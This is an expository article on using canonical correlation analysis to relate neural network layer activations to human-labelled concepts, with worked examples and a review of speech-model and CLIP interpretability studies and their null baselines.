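# Canonical correlation between neural network activations and human-labelled concepts: what a high value shows about representation and use

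## What does canonical correlation analysis measure between a layer and a set of labels?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of variables that describe the same cases. It takes a weighted sum of the variables in each set and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. This maximum correlation is the canonical correlation. Harold Hotelling introduced the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) for problems such as comparing people's scores on several mental tests with several of their physical measurements.

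Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also use CCA to relate a network's activations to human labels for its inputs, such as the part of speech of each word or the identity of each speaker. If the canonical correlation is high, they tend to conclude that the network represents the labelled concept. That may be right, but "represents" can mean several things, and a high correlation is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

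### Activations, labels and correlation

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Recording the activations of p units in one layer for n inputs gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns.

The concept labels fill a second matrix, Y, with the same n rows. A numerical label such as a speaker's age takes one column. A categorical label takes one column per class, with a 1 in the column for the input's class and 0 in the others (one-hot coding). *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) uses one-hot coding for the identity of 500 words. For parts of speech, it gives each word 45 numbers, one per grammatical tag, based on how often the word carries that tag in a hand-annotated corpus.

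A speech network produces a set of activations for every short slice of sound, while a label belongs to a whole word or phoneme (a single speech sound), so researchers must first decide how to get one set of activations per label. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025), which compares two families of speech models, averages the activations over the middle third of each phoneme and over the full length of each word. It samples at most 15 occurrences of each of 500 words, so X has at most 7,500 rows.

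The correlation between two variables u and v is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

corr(u, v) = cov(u, v) / (sd(u) · sd(v))

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the shared variance, the fraction of one variable's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means a shared variance of only 25 percent.

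Correlating every unit in a layer with every label, one pair at a time, can miss much of the relationship between X and Y. Hotelling made this point about farm prices. The consumption of wheat may depend as much on the prices of potatoes, rye and barley as on the price of wheat, so an economist who studies one commodity at a time will go wrong. Similarly, a label may be related to a combination of units, as an example with only two units shows.

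### Two units and one concept

Let z be a concept with variance 1, and let e be noise with variance 100, independent of z. Unit 1 has activation h1 = z + e, and unit 2 has activation h2 = e.

Unit 1 has variance 101 and covariance 1 with z, so its correlation with z is 1/√101, just under 0.10. Unit 2 contains no z, and its correlation with z is 0. The difference between the two units, h1 − h2, is exactly the concept z, but a researcher who checked each unit separately would conclude that the layer has almost nothing to do with the concept.

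The construction comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one recording channel that picks up a signal of interest together with a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another that picks up only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal. Unit 2 is useful here because it measures the distractor that has to be subtracted.

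### The definition

CCA looks for such combinations systematically. It searches over all weight vectors a (one weight per unit) and b (one weight per label column) for the pair that solves

maximise corr(Xa, Yb)

The maximum is the first canonical correlation. The vectors a and b are the canonical weights, and the weighted sums Xa and Yb are the canonical variates. Flipping the sign of a flips the sign of the correlation, so the maximum is never negative. A concept that varies inversely with the activations therefore scores as high as one that varies with them.

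The second pair is found by the same maximisation, except that the new Xa must be uncorrelated with the first Xa, and the new Yb with the first Yb. Each later pair must be uncorrelated with all earlier ones in the same way. The number of pairs equals the number of independent columns in whichever of the two sets has fewer. One-hot labels with K classes therefore give at most K − 1 pairs, because the K columns always add up to 1, which makes one of them redundant.

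Each variate also correlates only with its own partner on the other side, although the constraints do not require this. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025) give a short proof in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*. Suppose some weighted sum of activations were uncorrelated with the first activation variate but correlated with the first label variate. Mixing a small amount α of it into the first activation variate would add a term proportional to α to the correlation with the label variate and subtract one proportional to α², so for small α the correlation would rise. This is a contradiction, because the correlation was already at its maximum.

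CCA returns a list of correlations, which researchers often reduce to one number. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) describes the standard score as the sum or mean of the correlations, but uses a weighted mean called projection-weighted CCA. The comparison of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 averages nine projection-weighted scores for each value it reports. A published "CCA score" of 0.6 may therefore measure something quite different from a first canonical correlation of 0.6, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

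### How to compute it

The maximisation has an exact solution, so it needs no trial and error. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the core of the procedure as a short algorithm. The steps below also include the preparation and the final conversion.

1. Centre the data: subtract from each column of X and Y its own mean.
2. Compute the covariances among the units (Σxx), among the label columns (Σyy), and between units and label columns (Σxy).
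3. Whiten each side: multiply X by Σxx^(-1/2) and Y by Σyy^(-1/2). Every column now has variance 1, and no two columns on the same side correlate.
4. Form the matrix M = Σxx^(-1/2) Σxy Σyy^(-1/2), which holds the covariances between the whitened units and the whitened labels.
5. Take the singular value decomposition of M, a standard factorisation that writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. The amounts of stretch, known as singular values, are the canonical correlations, from largest to smallest.
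6. Multiply the singular vectors for the activation side by Σxx^(-1/2), and those for the label side by Σyy^(-1/2), to get the canonical weights for the original units and labels.

On whitened data, any weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1 also has variance 1, so the denominator of the correlation is always 1 and only the covariance remains to be maximised. The largest covariance that two unit-length weight vectors can produce is, by definition, the largest singular value of M. *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) defines CCA as the whitening of both sides that leaves each variable correlated with at most one variable on the other side. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) applies the same formula to the image and text activations of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

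Whitening also removes the original scale of the units, so a faint pattern of activity can score as high as a dominant one.

The calculation for the two-unit layer can be done by hand. The covariance matrix of the units, Σxx, has the rows (101, 100) and (100, 100), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.01). The covariances of the two units with z are 1 and 0. Multiplying the inverse by these covariances gives the canonical weights 1 and −1, which combine the units as h1 − h2. Since z is a single label with variance 1, M has one column, and its only singular value is the length of that column, 1. Before whitening, the two units together have a variance of about 200.5 along one axis (roughly their sum) and about 0.5 along the other (roughly their difference), and whitening rescales both variances to 1.

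Step 3 needs an inverse of Σxx, which does not exist if one unit is an exact weighted sum of others and is unreliable if one unit nearly is. Σyy has no inverse when the labels are one-hot, because one column is redundant. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (Rainforth and Wood, 2015) avoids the inversion by using a more stable sequence of matrix factorisations. Others add a small constant to the diagonals of Σxx and Σyy, which makes both matrices invertible and keeps the weights from growing too large. This is a form of regularisation, and its strength also affects the reported value.

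### Correlations as angles

Hotelling gave a geometric interpretation of this. Each centred column of X or Y contains n numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space. The correlation between any two columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The weighted sums of the activations form one subspace, and the weighted sums of the labels form another. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between directions in the two subspaces that are at right angles to those already chosen.

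In the two-unit layer, the arrow for z is at 84.3 degrees to unit 1 and 90 degrees to unit 2, and the two units are only 5.7 degrees apart. But z lies in the plane the units span, so its angle to that plane is zero. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that a sample canonical correlation equals 1 exactly when the two subspaces have a direction in common. The arrows that span the subspaces can point almost anywhere. Since every added unit can enlarge the activation subspace, that subspace can come close to the labels by chance when a layer has many units and few inputs.

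### With labels on one side, CCA is a linear probe

CCA can look exotic next to the methods most researchers know. With labels on one side, it reduces to two of the most familiar.

With a single numerical label y, CCA only has to choose weights for the activations, since multiplying y by a constant does not affect a correlation. It finds the weighted sum of activations that correlates best with y. Ordinary linear regression finds the same sum, because the weights that minimise the squared error of prediction also maximise the correlation between prediction and label. Statisticians call that correlation the multiple correlation, R, and its square is the R² that regression software reports. In the two-unit layer, a regression of z on h1 and h2 has an R² of 1.

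With several labels, Hotelling describes the greatest canonical correlation as "the maximum multiple correlation with either set" of a freely chosen linear function of the other. CCA finds the weighted sum of labels that a linear regression on the activations can predict best, and the canonical correlation is the correlation between that sum and its prediction. The square of this correlation is the fraction of the variance in the weighted sum of labels that the regression explains. It is easy to misread as a fraction of the variance in the activations.

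Now take one-hot class labels. In this case CCA gives the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, a classification method from the same decade, which looks for the weighted sum of measurements that best separates classes. *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) and Rainforth and Wood both state the equivalence, and it takes only a few steps to see why it holds. Fix the activation weights a. Choosing the label weights b amounts to assigning one number to each class, and the numbers that correlate best with Xa are the class averages of Xa. The squared correlation is then the variance between class averages divided by the total variance of Xa. Discriminant analysis maximises a slightly different ratio, λ, the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. Total variance is the sum of the two, so

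ρ² = λ / (1 + λ)

where ρ is the canonical correlation. As ρ rises whenever λ rises, the same weights maximise both. With two classes the methods collapse into one another: *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) codes the classes as +1 and −1, runs a linear regression, and obtains weights proportional to those of discriminant analysis.

Haufe and colleagues simulate an example with two channels and two classes. The class averages in channel 1 are 1.5 and −1.5, and channel 2 has the same average in both classes. Channel 1 correlates with the class label at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so a weighted sum can cancel part of it. The best weights are 1 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2. With these weights, the variance is 2.25 between classes and 0.42 within them, so their ratio λ is about 5.4, and the weighted sum correlates with the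 class label at 0.92.

The larger weight belongs to the channel that has no information about the class, so anyone who looked for the concept by looking for large weights would pick the wrong channel. Similarly, the weights 1 and −1 in the two-unit layer make unit 2 look as important to z as unit 1. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, on software for brain-computer interfaces, repeats the warning for canonical weights in particular. Haufe and colleagues propose a remedy for linear models, which for a single concept amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. For the two-unit layer, this correctly gives 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2.

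In interpretability, a probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from activations. CCA between a layer and a set of labels is therefore a kind of linear probe, though it reports a correlation where most probes report accuracy. It is subject to the same doubts as other linear probes. For instance, it can miss a nonlinear relation, so a low value is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Karakasis and Saad note that two sets of variables may share a common factor while every canonical correlation stays below 1, because the factor is a nonlinear function of the variables.

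In one respect CCA is a more lenient test than a probe. A probe's target is fixed before training, whereas CCA also fits b, so the first canonical correlation reflects whichever contrast among the labels is easiest to predict from the layer. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports high first canonical correlations in every layer of its speech models, for both phones (speech sounds) and words. According to the paper, this is because a single projection that separates one phone from all the others is enough for a very high correlation. If a layer identifies one of 40 phones perfectly but cannot tell the other 39 apart, the first canonical correlation is 1, the remaining 38 are 0, and the mean of all 39 is below 0.03. Only the mean gives a fair idea of how well the layer distinguishes phones.

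The link with discriminant analysis also depends on Y being a matrix of labels. Some researchers instead use a second set of measurements, such as word vectors from another model as a proxy for word meaning. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (Zhang and Gaynanova, 2018) proves that CCA between two sets of measurements still finds the discriminant directions if the sets share nothing beyond class membership. If they share anything else, CCA finds additional pairs for it, and these may have the highest correlations, so a high first canonical correlation need not involve the intended concept.

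### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a paper reports a canonical correlation of 0.9 between one layer of a language model and part-of-speech labels. Strictly, as Karakasis and Saad put it, this shows that some linear combination on one side agrees with some linear combination on the other. They add that the transformations can manufacture the agreement, especially when the search covers a rich class of them. Readers usually want to conclude more than that, and there are at least four claims they might have in mind:

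- The association is real. It would appear again in new inputs from the same source.
- The concept is decodable. A simple model trained on the activations can predict it on new data.
- The concept has a large variance share. The labels account for a large fraction of the total variance of the activations.
- The network uses the concept. Changing the information about it in the activations, and nothing else, would change what the network outputs.

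Some of these can be true without the others, and the two-unit layer shows this for most of them. Its correlation of 1 follows from how the units are defined, so the association is real and not a sampling accident. The concept can be decoded perfectly by subtracting one unit from the other. Yet it accounts for a tiny share of the variance, because almost all the variance in either unit comes from e.

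With enough inputs, a correlation of 0.1 can be beyond doubt and still be useless for prediction. Even at ρ = 0.9, the typical error of a linear prediction is 0.44 of the label's own standard deviation. This fraction is √(1 − ρ²), which Hotelling discusses under the name of the alienation coefficient. When both variates follow a joint normal distribution, a formula in Karakasis and Saad converts the canonical correlation of each pair into mutual information, −½ log(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to about 0.2 bits, 0.9 to about 1.2 bits and 0.99 to about 2.8 bits. One-hot labels are not normally distributed, so for them these figures are only a rough guide to how much difference there is between 0.9 and 1. With many classes, the first correlation may concern only one of them. A real, decodable association may also belong to a confound, another variable that varies with the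 concept and could produce the correlation by itself.

The claim about use matters most to anybody who wants to predict or alter what a network does, but the calculation supports it least. M is computed only from X and Y, so it does not depend on the network's output or on the readout, the later part of the network that turns these activations into an output. Two networks with identical activations in this layer have the same canonical correlations with z, even if one readout subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and the other ignores both units.

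## How have researchers used it to link networks to human concepts?

To apply CCA to a concept, researchers must first turn the concept into numbers for the matrix Y, and the meaning of a high score depends on how they do this. Some use one-hot labels, while others use word vectors, word counts, captions, or the activations of a second network trained on the labels.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

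In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) studied when a language model learns parts of speech and topics during training. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since displaced, to predict the next word in about 227 million words of Wikipedia text.

They then trained several smaller networks, called taggers, to predict the next word's tag instead of the next word. Some taggers predicted parts of speech, from a coarse set of 17 tags or a fine set of 36. Others predicted semantic categories, and one predicted topic, defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. Saphra and Lopez reasoned that a language model that encodes a category should resemble a network trained specifically to predict it. They ran the language model and each tagger over the same 191,000 words of test text and compared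 the two sets of activations using SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards the directions with the least variance in each set.

Saphra and Lopez did not expect scores near 1. Two language models with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, scored only about 0.64 when compared with each other, and they took this as a practical ceiling. To find a floor, they retrained the taggers on randomly shuffled tags. Shuffled tags contain no useful information about parts of speech, yet the taggers' activations still correlated with those of the language model. Saphra and Lopez think the structure of the text shapes a network's activations even when the labels are random. This is plausible, since both networks read the same words and their activations will have a good deal of information about those words in common, whatever the training task.

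For topic, the language model correlated *less* in the recurrent layers with the tagger trained on true topics than with the one trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez infer that, early in training, the language model had removed so much of the context that identifies a topic that it retained less than a tagger memorises by accident. Its correlation with the true-topic tagger rose during training, possibly because the model began to keep more long-distance context.

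Another possible explanation is that the gap comes from how training on true topics changes the tagger, not from the language model. A tagger can predict the article better if it carries the same information from word to word and drops the details of each word. Training on shuffled labels does not encourage this, so the activations of a tagger trained that way may stay closer to a general description of the recent words, which language modelling also requires. The correlations do not show which explanation is right, and under either one the raw topic score does not measure how much topic information the language model has. This problem was visible only because of the shuffled baseline. The topic tagger was also not very accurate, naming the right article for 36 percent of the next words, against 5 percent with shuffled labels.

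Coarse part-of-speech tags gave the highest scores in the recurrent layers, while topic gave the lowest and was the slowest to settle. In the paper's summary, "part-of-speech is learned earlier than topic". But the ranking changed when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one. The coarse tags no longer led consistently, and the fine part-of-speech tags produced the most similar activations. Differences in training data may also have affected the ranking. The taggers for coarse parts of speech and for topic learned from text that the language model had also seen in training, which may increase the similarity, according to the paper. The other taggers learned from a different corpus.

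Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers. The probes gave much the same results from the start of training to the end, although the language model was still improving. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how a network learns. But the probe results and the comparison with a tagger could both be correct, because they measure different things. The probe measures whether a concept is decodable, and a word's part of speech may be decodable almost from the beginning while the activations go on changing in other ways.

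### Speech models, layer by layer

Speech researchers have more often put the concept itself, or a numerical description of it, into Y. Much of this work comes from Ankita Pasad and colleagues, who study self-supervised speech models. These models train on recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting what belongs in a masked stretch of sound. The training uses no phone or word labels, so the models' activations might not distinguish one phone or word from another.

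In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu examined wav2vec 2.0 in versions with 12 and 24 transformer layers. They correlated its activations with three kinds of vector:

- Mel filter bank features, a standard description of the frequencies in a slice of sound (about 150,000 slices).
- Acoustic word vectors, which place words that sound alike close together (about 4,800 spoken words).
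- GloVe vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar written contexts, and which stand in for meaning (the same 4,800 words).

For phone labels and word labels, they used mutual information instead of CCA. The correlation with frequency features was highest in the last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers, which come right after them. The correlation with GloVe was highest in layers 7 and 8 of the smaller model and in layers 14 to 16 of the larger one trained on 60,000 hours of speech. Towards the end of the network, the activations became more similar to the input again, which makes sense for a model trained to identify masked pieces of its input. The paper describes a hierarchy, with acoustic information in the shallowest layers, followed by phones, word identity and word meaning.

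*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* extended the method to ten models in 2024. It also used CCA for word identity, with about 7,000 spoken examples of 500 words. For pronunciation, syntax and meaning, Pasad and colleagues used 364,000 examples of 9,900 words. The syntactic vector for "light", for example, has values of 0.52 for noun, 0.41 for adjective and small values for proper noun and verb. The semantic vectors have 41 entries for broad senses of nouns and verbs, and the vector for "family" has values of 0.96 for the sense "group" and 0.04 for "act".

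Correlation with pronunciation peaked in lower layers than correlation with syntax or meaning. The peak's position also depended on how a model was trained. It was near the middle layers in models trained to recover low-level features of the sound, and in much higher layers in models trained to predict clusters of a network's intermediate activations. Pasad and colleagues also found that activations for a single slice of sound from the centre of a word correlated with the word's identity as highly as activations averaged over the whole word.

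The syntactic and semantic results need careful interpretation because each word has one fixed vector. "Light" gets the same numbers whether the speaker means a lamp or a suitcase that weighs little. A high correlation therefore cannot show that a layer registers a word's grammatical role in its sentence, since a layer that only identified which word was spoken could correlate with any fixed property of words. The two sets of vectors also overlap, because the semantic vectors have 26 entries for nouns and 15 for verbs and so distinguish nouns from verbs. This overlap may partly explain why syntax and meaning peaked in the same layers of the smaller models. Pasad and colleagues suggest instead that these models use most of their layers for local sound and have little room to separate the two.

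Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, covers fifteen models, including Whisper, which OpenAI trained on speech paired with text. In Whisper, the correlation with word identity rose steadily to the last layer, while the correlation with phones peaked earlier. The model VG-HuBERT starts as a copy of HuBERT and is then trained on images with spoken captions. The correlation with phones was far lower in its last layers than in HuBERT's. The thesis also repeats the syntactic test with tag frequencies from literary texts instead of news, and the curves kept their shape.

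As a baseline, Pasad included untrained networks with random weights. Their curves looked different from those of the trained models, so she concluded that the architecture had not produced the patterns, and left the untrained networks out of the tests of pronunciation, syntax and meaning. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is which layer scores highest, but it gives readers no baseline for judging whether a given syntax score is high.

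### Does CCA avoid the problems of trained probes?

In their 2021 paper, Pasad, Chou and Livescu chose CCA partly because training a classifier takes extra work and its results depend, in ways that are hard to trace, on the researchers' design decisions. The 2024 paper adds that these decisions have confounding effects, which make probe scores hard to interpret. This concern is reasonable, because a probe with hidden layers may compute a concept that is not easy to read from the network's activations, and a probe's accuracy depends on its size, its learning rate and when training stops. CCA also accepts continuous vectors such as GloVe, while a classifier needs discrete classes.

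With one-hot labels, CCA is a linear probe fitted to the labels, so the 2021 paper's name for its methods, "non-parametric probes", is misleading for CCA. Pasad's thesis lists the canonical weights as learnable parameters, alongside those of a linear classifier, and CCA has no fewer of them. With 39 phones, a linear classifier has 39 weights per unit plus 39 constants, while CCA has up to 39 weights per unit plus up to 39 × 39 weights for the labels.

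With CCA, researchers don't have to choose optimisation settings such as the learning rate and the stopping point. They still have to decide how to average the activations over a word, how many examples to take, how strongly to regularise and how to combine the correlations into one score. CCA is also faster than a linear classifier on an ordinary processor, where Pasad timed one run for the 500 word labels at 4.3 seconds for CCA and 85 seconds for the classifier. On a graphics processor, CCA was no faster, taking 1.9 seconds against the classifier's 1.7.

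The thesis also compares CCA with a linear classifier on the same data. For phones in a model called data2vec, CCA scores and classifier accuracy both peaked twice across the layers, while three other measures of similarity peaked once, at layer 4, and then fell. One would expect this pattern if CCA and a linear classifier do much the same thing. But the classifier's accuracy tended to stay high over a wider range of layers, including some where the canonical correlations had declined.

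Pasad attributes the difference to what each method optimises, since CCA assesses how well two spaces align and a classifier extracts whatever separates the classes. This can hardly be the whole explanation with one-hot labels, because aligning with the labels means separating the classes. A simpler possibility is that accuracy reaches its ceiling sooner. Suppose two classes are equally common and the weighted sum of activations has the same normally distributed noise in both. We can then use the relation ρ² = λ / (1 + λ) to convert a canonical correlation into the best possible accuracy, which is 99.9 percent for a correlation of 0.95 and still 98 percent for 0.90. The correlation could therefore decline visibly from one layer to the next while the accuracy hardly changed.

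Pasad and colleagues tested whether two recordings contained the same word by measuring the angle between their averaged activations, a method that requires no fitting. WavLM did much better than wav2vec 2.0 on this test, although CCA found that the two models correlate about equally well with word identity. When the researchers trained a small recurrent network to do the task, the gap nearly closed, with average precisions of 0.95 and 0.93 (a perfect score is 1). Both models contained information about word identity, but extracting it from wav2vec 2.0 required fitted weights. CCA also fits weights, which is why its results agreed with those of the trained network.

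CCA is still a reasonable choice despite these limits, because a linear probe with an exact solution is easy to repeat and hard to tune towards a preferred result.

### A worked example: HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

Robin Huo and Ewan Dunbar used the method better than most, because they changed how the models were trained instead of only comparing finished ones. Their study, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, starts from Pasad's finding that the correlations with phones and words drop sharply in wav2vec 2.0's last layers but not in HuBERT's.

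The two models have similar architectures and differ mainly in training. Both predict a target for each masked slice of sound. HuBERT chooses the target from a fixed set of clusters, while wav2vec 2.0 has a contrastive objective, distinguishing the right target from wrong ones taken from the same recording. HuBERT also trains in several rounds, a process called iterative refinement. The first round uses clusters of simple acoustic features. Researchers then cluster the trained network's activations and train a new network from scratch on these clusters. wav2vec 2.0 trains only once and learns its targets during training.

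To separate the two factors, Huo and Dunbar built a version of HuBERT with the contrastive objective. They trained the original and the modified version for a first and a second round, which gave four models, each with 250,000 training updates on 960 hours of audiobooks. They then measured every layer as follows:

1. Run recordings from a separate part of the audiobook collection through the model and save the activations.
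2. Sample up to 200 examples of each of 39 phones, which gives at most 7,800 rows, and up to 15 examples of each of 500 words. For speakers, take every utterance.
3. Average the activations over the middle third of each phone and over the whole of each word or utterance, and code the labels as one-hot columns.
4. Divide the sample into parts for fitting the canonical weights, for choosing the two regularisation constants (one for the activations and one for the labels) and for testing.
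5. Combine the canonical correlations into a projection-weighted mean, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the input.
6. Do this for three divisions of each of three samples, and average the nine scores.

They applied the same procedure to a HuBERT with random weights, as a baseline.

From the middle layers on, the correlations depended much more on the round of training than on the objective. In the first-round models, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting value. In the second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. The correlation with phones dropped steeply after layer 9 in the first-round models but not in the second-round models. The correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers of the first-round models but dropped markedly in the final layers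 of the second-round models.

Huo and Dunbar tested whether more total training could explain the second-round models' results. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined, and it still behaved like a first-round model. When they trained HuBERT for a third round, the correlation with words rose again, the correlation with speakers fell further in the final layers, and the correlation with phones stayed about the same.

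This kind of comparison is more convincing than a single score. Every model went through the same procedure with the same labels and number of examples, so a flaw that raised all the scores equally would not create a difference between the rounds. The 0.06 difference between the two peaks is less certain, because Huo and Dunbar trained each version once and scores might vary somewhat between training runs. The pattern in the final layers is more reliable, since it appeared with both objectives.

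It is less clear which part of iterative refinement matters. Between the first and second rounds, the number of clusters rose from 100 to 500 and their source changed from acoustic features to activations, so finer targets may explain some of the improvement. They probably do not explain all of it, because the correlation with words increased again in the third round, when the number of clusters stayed at 500. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to models of this family and to the three correlations they measured, and note that other tests might show that the objective does matter.

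### From labels to discovered concepts

In the speech studies, the researchers choose the concept before they run CCA. More recently, researchers have also used CCA to find directions and name them afterwards.

In *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025) ask whether one can explain the structure of document embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to whole texts. They suggest correlating the embeddings with features that people can understand, such as topics and linguistic features. For their own experiment, they took posts from 20 internet newsgroups, computed a 750-number embedding of each, and correlated the embeddings with word-frequency scores for up to about a thousand words. A word's score is high if it is frequent in the post and rare elsewhere.

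The sparse version of CCA in this paper penalises weights, so most become exactly zero and each direction involves a manageable number of words. Ordinary CCA would give almost every word some weight. Wu and colleagues read the words with the largest weights. One direction separated posts about hardware ("disk", "scsi") from posts about operating systems and graphics ("windows", "graphics"). Another separated arguments about guns and general policy from arguments about the Middle East. On held-out documents, the method predicted about as well as its best competitor and ran between 100 and almost 1,000 times faster.

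The topics in this experiment come from the researchers' reading of the words and from colours they added to the plots. The calculation used no topic labels. Inferring concepts from the weights also carries the risk, described by Haufe and colleagues, that a large weight may only cancel noise. Sparsity leaves fewer weights to misread but does not remove the risk. Here, the groups of words are so coherent that noise cancellation is unlikely to explain most of them.

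Gordon and colleagues look for concepts shared between images and text. They compare CLIP's embeddings of photographs with its embeddings of captions such as "An image of a beagle", using 500 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CCA finds the directions in which the two sets of embeddings correlate most strongly. The researchers then multiply the image weights by the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, which is the correction that Haufe and colleagues recommend.

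To name the directions, which do not yet have labels, Gordon and colleagues average the image embeddings of each class and match directions to classes one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A direction therefore receives a name even if it fits no class well, or if it stands for something that many classes share, such as fur or an outdoor background. Whether the name is right depends on the similarity between the direction and the class average, which the canonical correlation does not measure.

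The method, SCoCCA, then describes a new image as a combination of a few named directions. Gordon and colleagues test the names by removing a concept from an embedding, or swapping it with another, and observing how a classifier responds. They can also turn an edited embedding back into a picture, for example with the cube and the cylinder exchanged. These edits go further than the speech studies because they change the activations. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves on CLIP's embeddings, so its response shows that the direction matters to their classifier. CLIP itself was trained to match images with captions, and it might rely on other directions to do so.

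### From "correlation" to "knowledge"

These papers often word their findings more precisely in the results than in the discussion. Huo and Dunbar report their main finding as "differences in canonical correlation", which is what they measured, but in the discussion they describe it as "more informative representations of words and phonemes". Pasad and colleagues write that speech models "encode" word identity, and they also refer to a layer's phonetic "content" and to "knowledge". Readers need to know which of the four claims (a real association, decodability, variance share or use) they can take from such words.

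The speech studies give good evidence of a real association. Pasad, Chou and Livescu repeated each measurement on four samples, and the canonical correlations typically varied by less than 0.02. The later studies also fitted the weights on one part of the data and computed the score on another, which supports decodability too. "Encodes word identity" is therefore a fair description if it means that a linear model can predict something about the word from the activations. A score of 0.66 does not show that the model can tell every word from every other, because it is an average over many contrasts, some easy and some hard. Saphra and Lopez's scores do not show decodability even in this limited sense, because they compare two networks rather than a network with labels.

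None of the speech studies reports what share of the variance in the activations the labels explain, so a higher score doesn't show that more of a layer's activity relates to phones, as the word "content" suggests. Projection-weighted scores partly reflect the size of each direction, but they are still averages of correlations.

Researchers tend to make claims about use when they explain why a score is high. Saphra and Lopez write that late in training "it increasingly benefits the model to represent" categories such as topic. Pasad infers from the rising word scores in Whisper that knowledge of words matters more than knowledge of phones for Whisper's task, which is predicting pieces of words. Huo and Dunbar hypothesize that intermediate layers keep or discard information "according to what is useful" for the training task.

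All three explanations depend on the assumption that if training has made a concept easier to find, the concept must help the network with its task. This is reasonable, but a concept can also become easier to find as a by-product of training, and none of these studies changed the information about a concept to see whether the network's predictions changed. Saphra and Lopez were aware of this gap, and mention translation systems in which a probe could often recover the correct tense from the activations even though the system then produced the wrong one.

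## How high can a canonical correlation be when there is no relationship?

The canonical correlation between a layer's activations and a set of labels can be close to 1 even when the two are unrelated. CCA chooses the weights that give the highest correlation in one sample, so chance patterns in that sample raise the score just as real relationships do. To judge a score, readers need a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when no relationship exists.

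### Why fitting the weights inflates the correlation

Suppose the best weights for all possible inputs produce a correlation of 0.3. In a sample, the same weights will produce about 0.3 on average. But CCA chooses the weights that produce the highest correlation in that sample, which is at least as high as the correlation from the first set. The sample value is therefore too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of weights.

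If 1,000 inputs are labelled with random numbers, a single unit typically correlates with the label at about 0.03. But a regression on 768 units, the width of a layer in the smaller speech models, has an average R² of 0.77, which is a correlation of about 0.88. This is because the centred label is a vector with a random direction in a 999-dimensional space, and the units span 768 of those dimensions, so on average they capture 768/999 of its squared length.

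With few enough inputs, the correlation is exactly 1. Centring leaves S samples with S − 1 dimensions. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than that must have a direction in common, just as two different planes through the same point in a room meet in a line. The first canonical correlation is therefore 1 whenever

rank(X) + rank(Y) > S − 1

Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that each further dimension of overlap forces another correlation to 1. With 768 units and one-hot labels for 39 phones, at least one correlation is 1 in any sample of 806 inputs or fewer, whatever the labels mean. With labels for 500 words, the same is true of any sample of 1,267 inputs or fewer.

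### The Wachter limit

Larger samples bring the correlation below 1, but it can stay high for a long time. In 1980, Kenneth Wachter worked out what happens when both sets of variables are large. Let there be K label columns, M units and S samples (M and S are the p and n of the earlier sections). If the labels and activations are independent, and K, M and S grow in fixed proportion, the top squared correlation approaches

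(√((M/S)(1 − K/S)) + √((K/S)(1 − M/S)))²

Changing the plus sign in the formula to a minus gives the lowest squared correlation. The other squared correlations fall between the lowest and the highest, and follow the Wachter distribution.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate a case with K = 100, M = 150 and S = 500, in which all 100 true correlations are 0. Here M/S is 0.3 and K/S is 0.2, so the highest sample correlation is √0.24 + √0.14, or about 0.86. The lowest is about 0.12.

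When K ≤ M, the mean of the squared correlations is M/S because, as in the regression example, each direction in the label subspace has, on average, a fraction M/S of its squared length in the activation subspace. The table gives the square root of this mean, which is slightly above the ordinary mean of the correlations.

| Case | Units (M) | Label columns (K) | Samples (S) | Top correlation | Root mean square |
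|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 150 | 100 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Phones | 768 | 39 | 7,800 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
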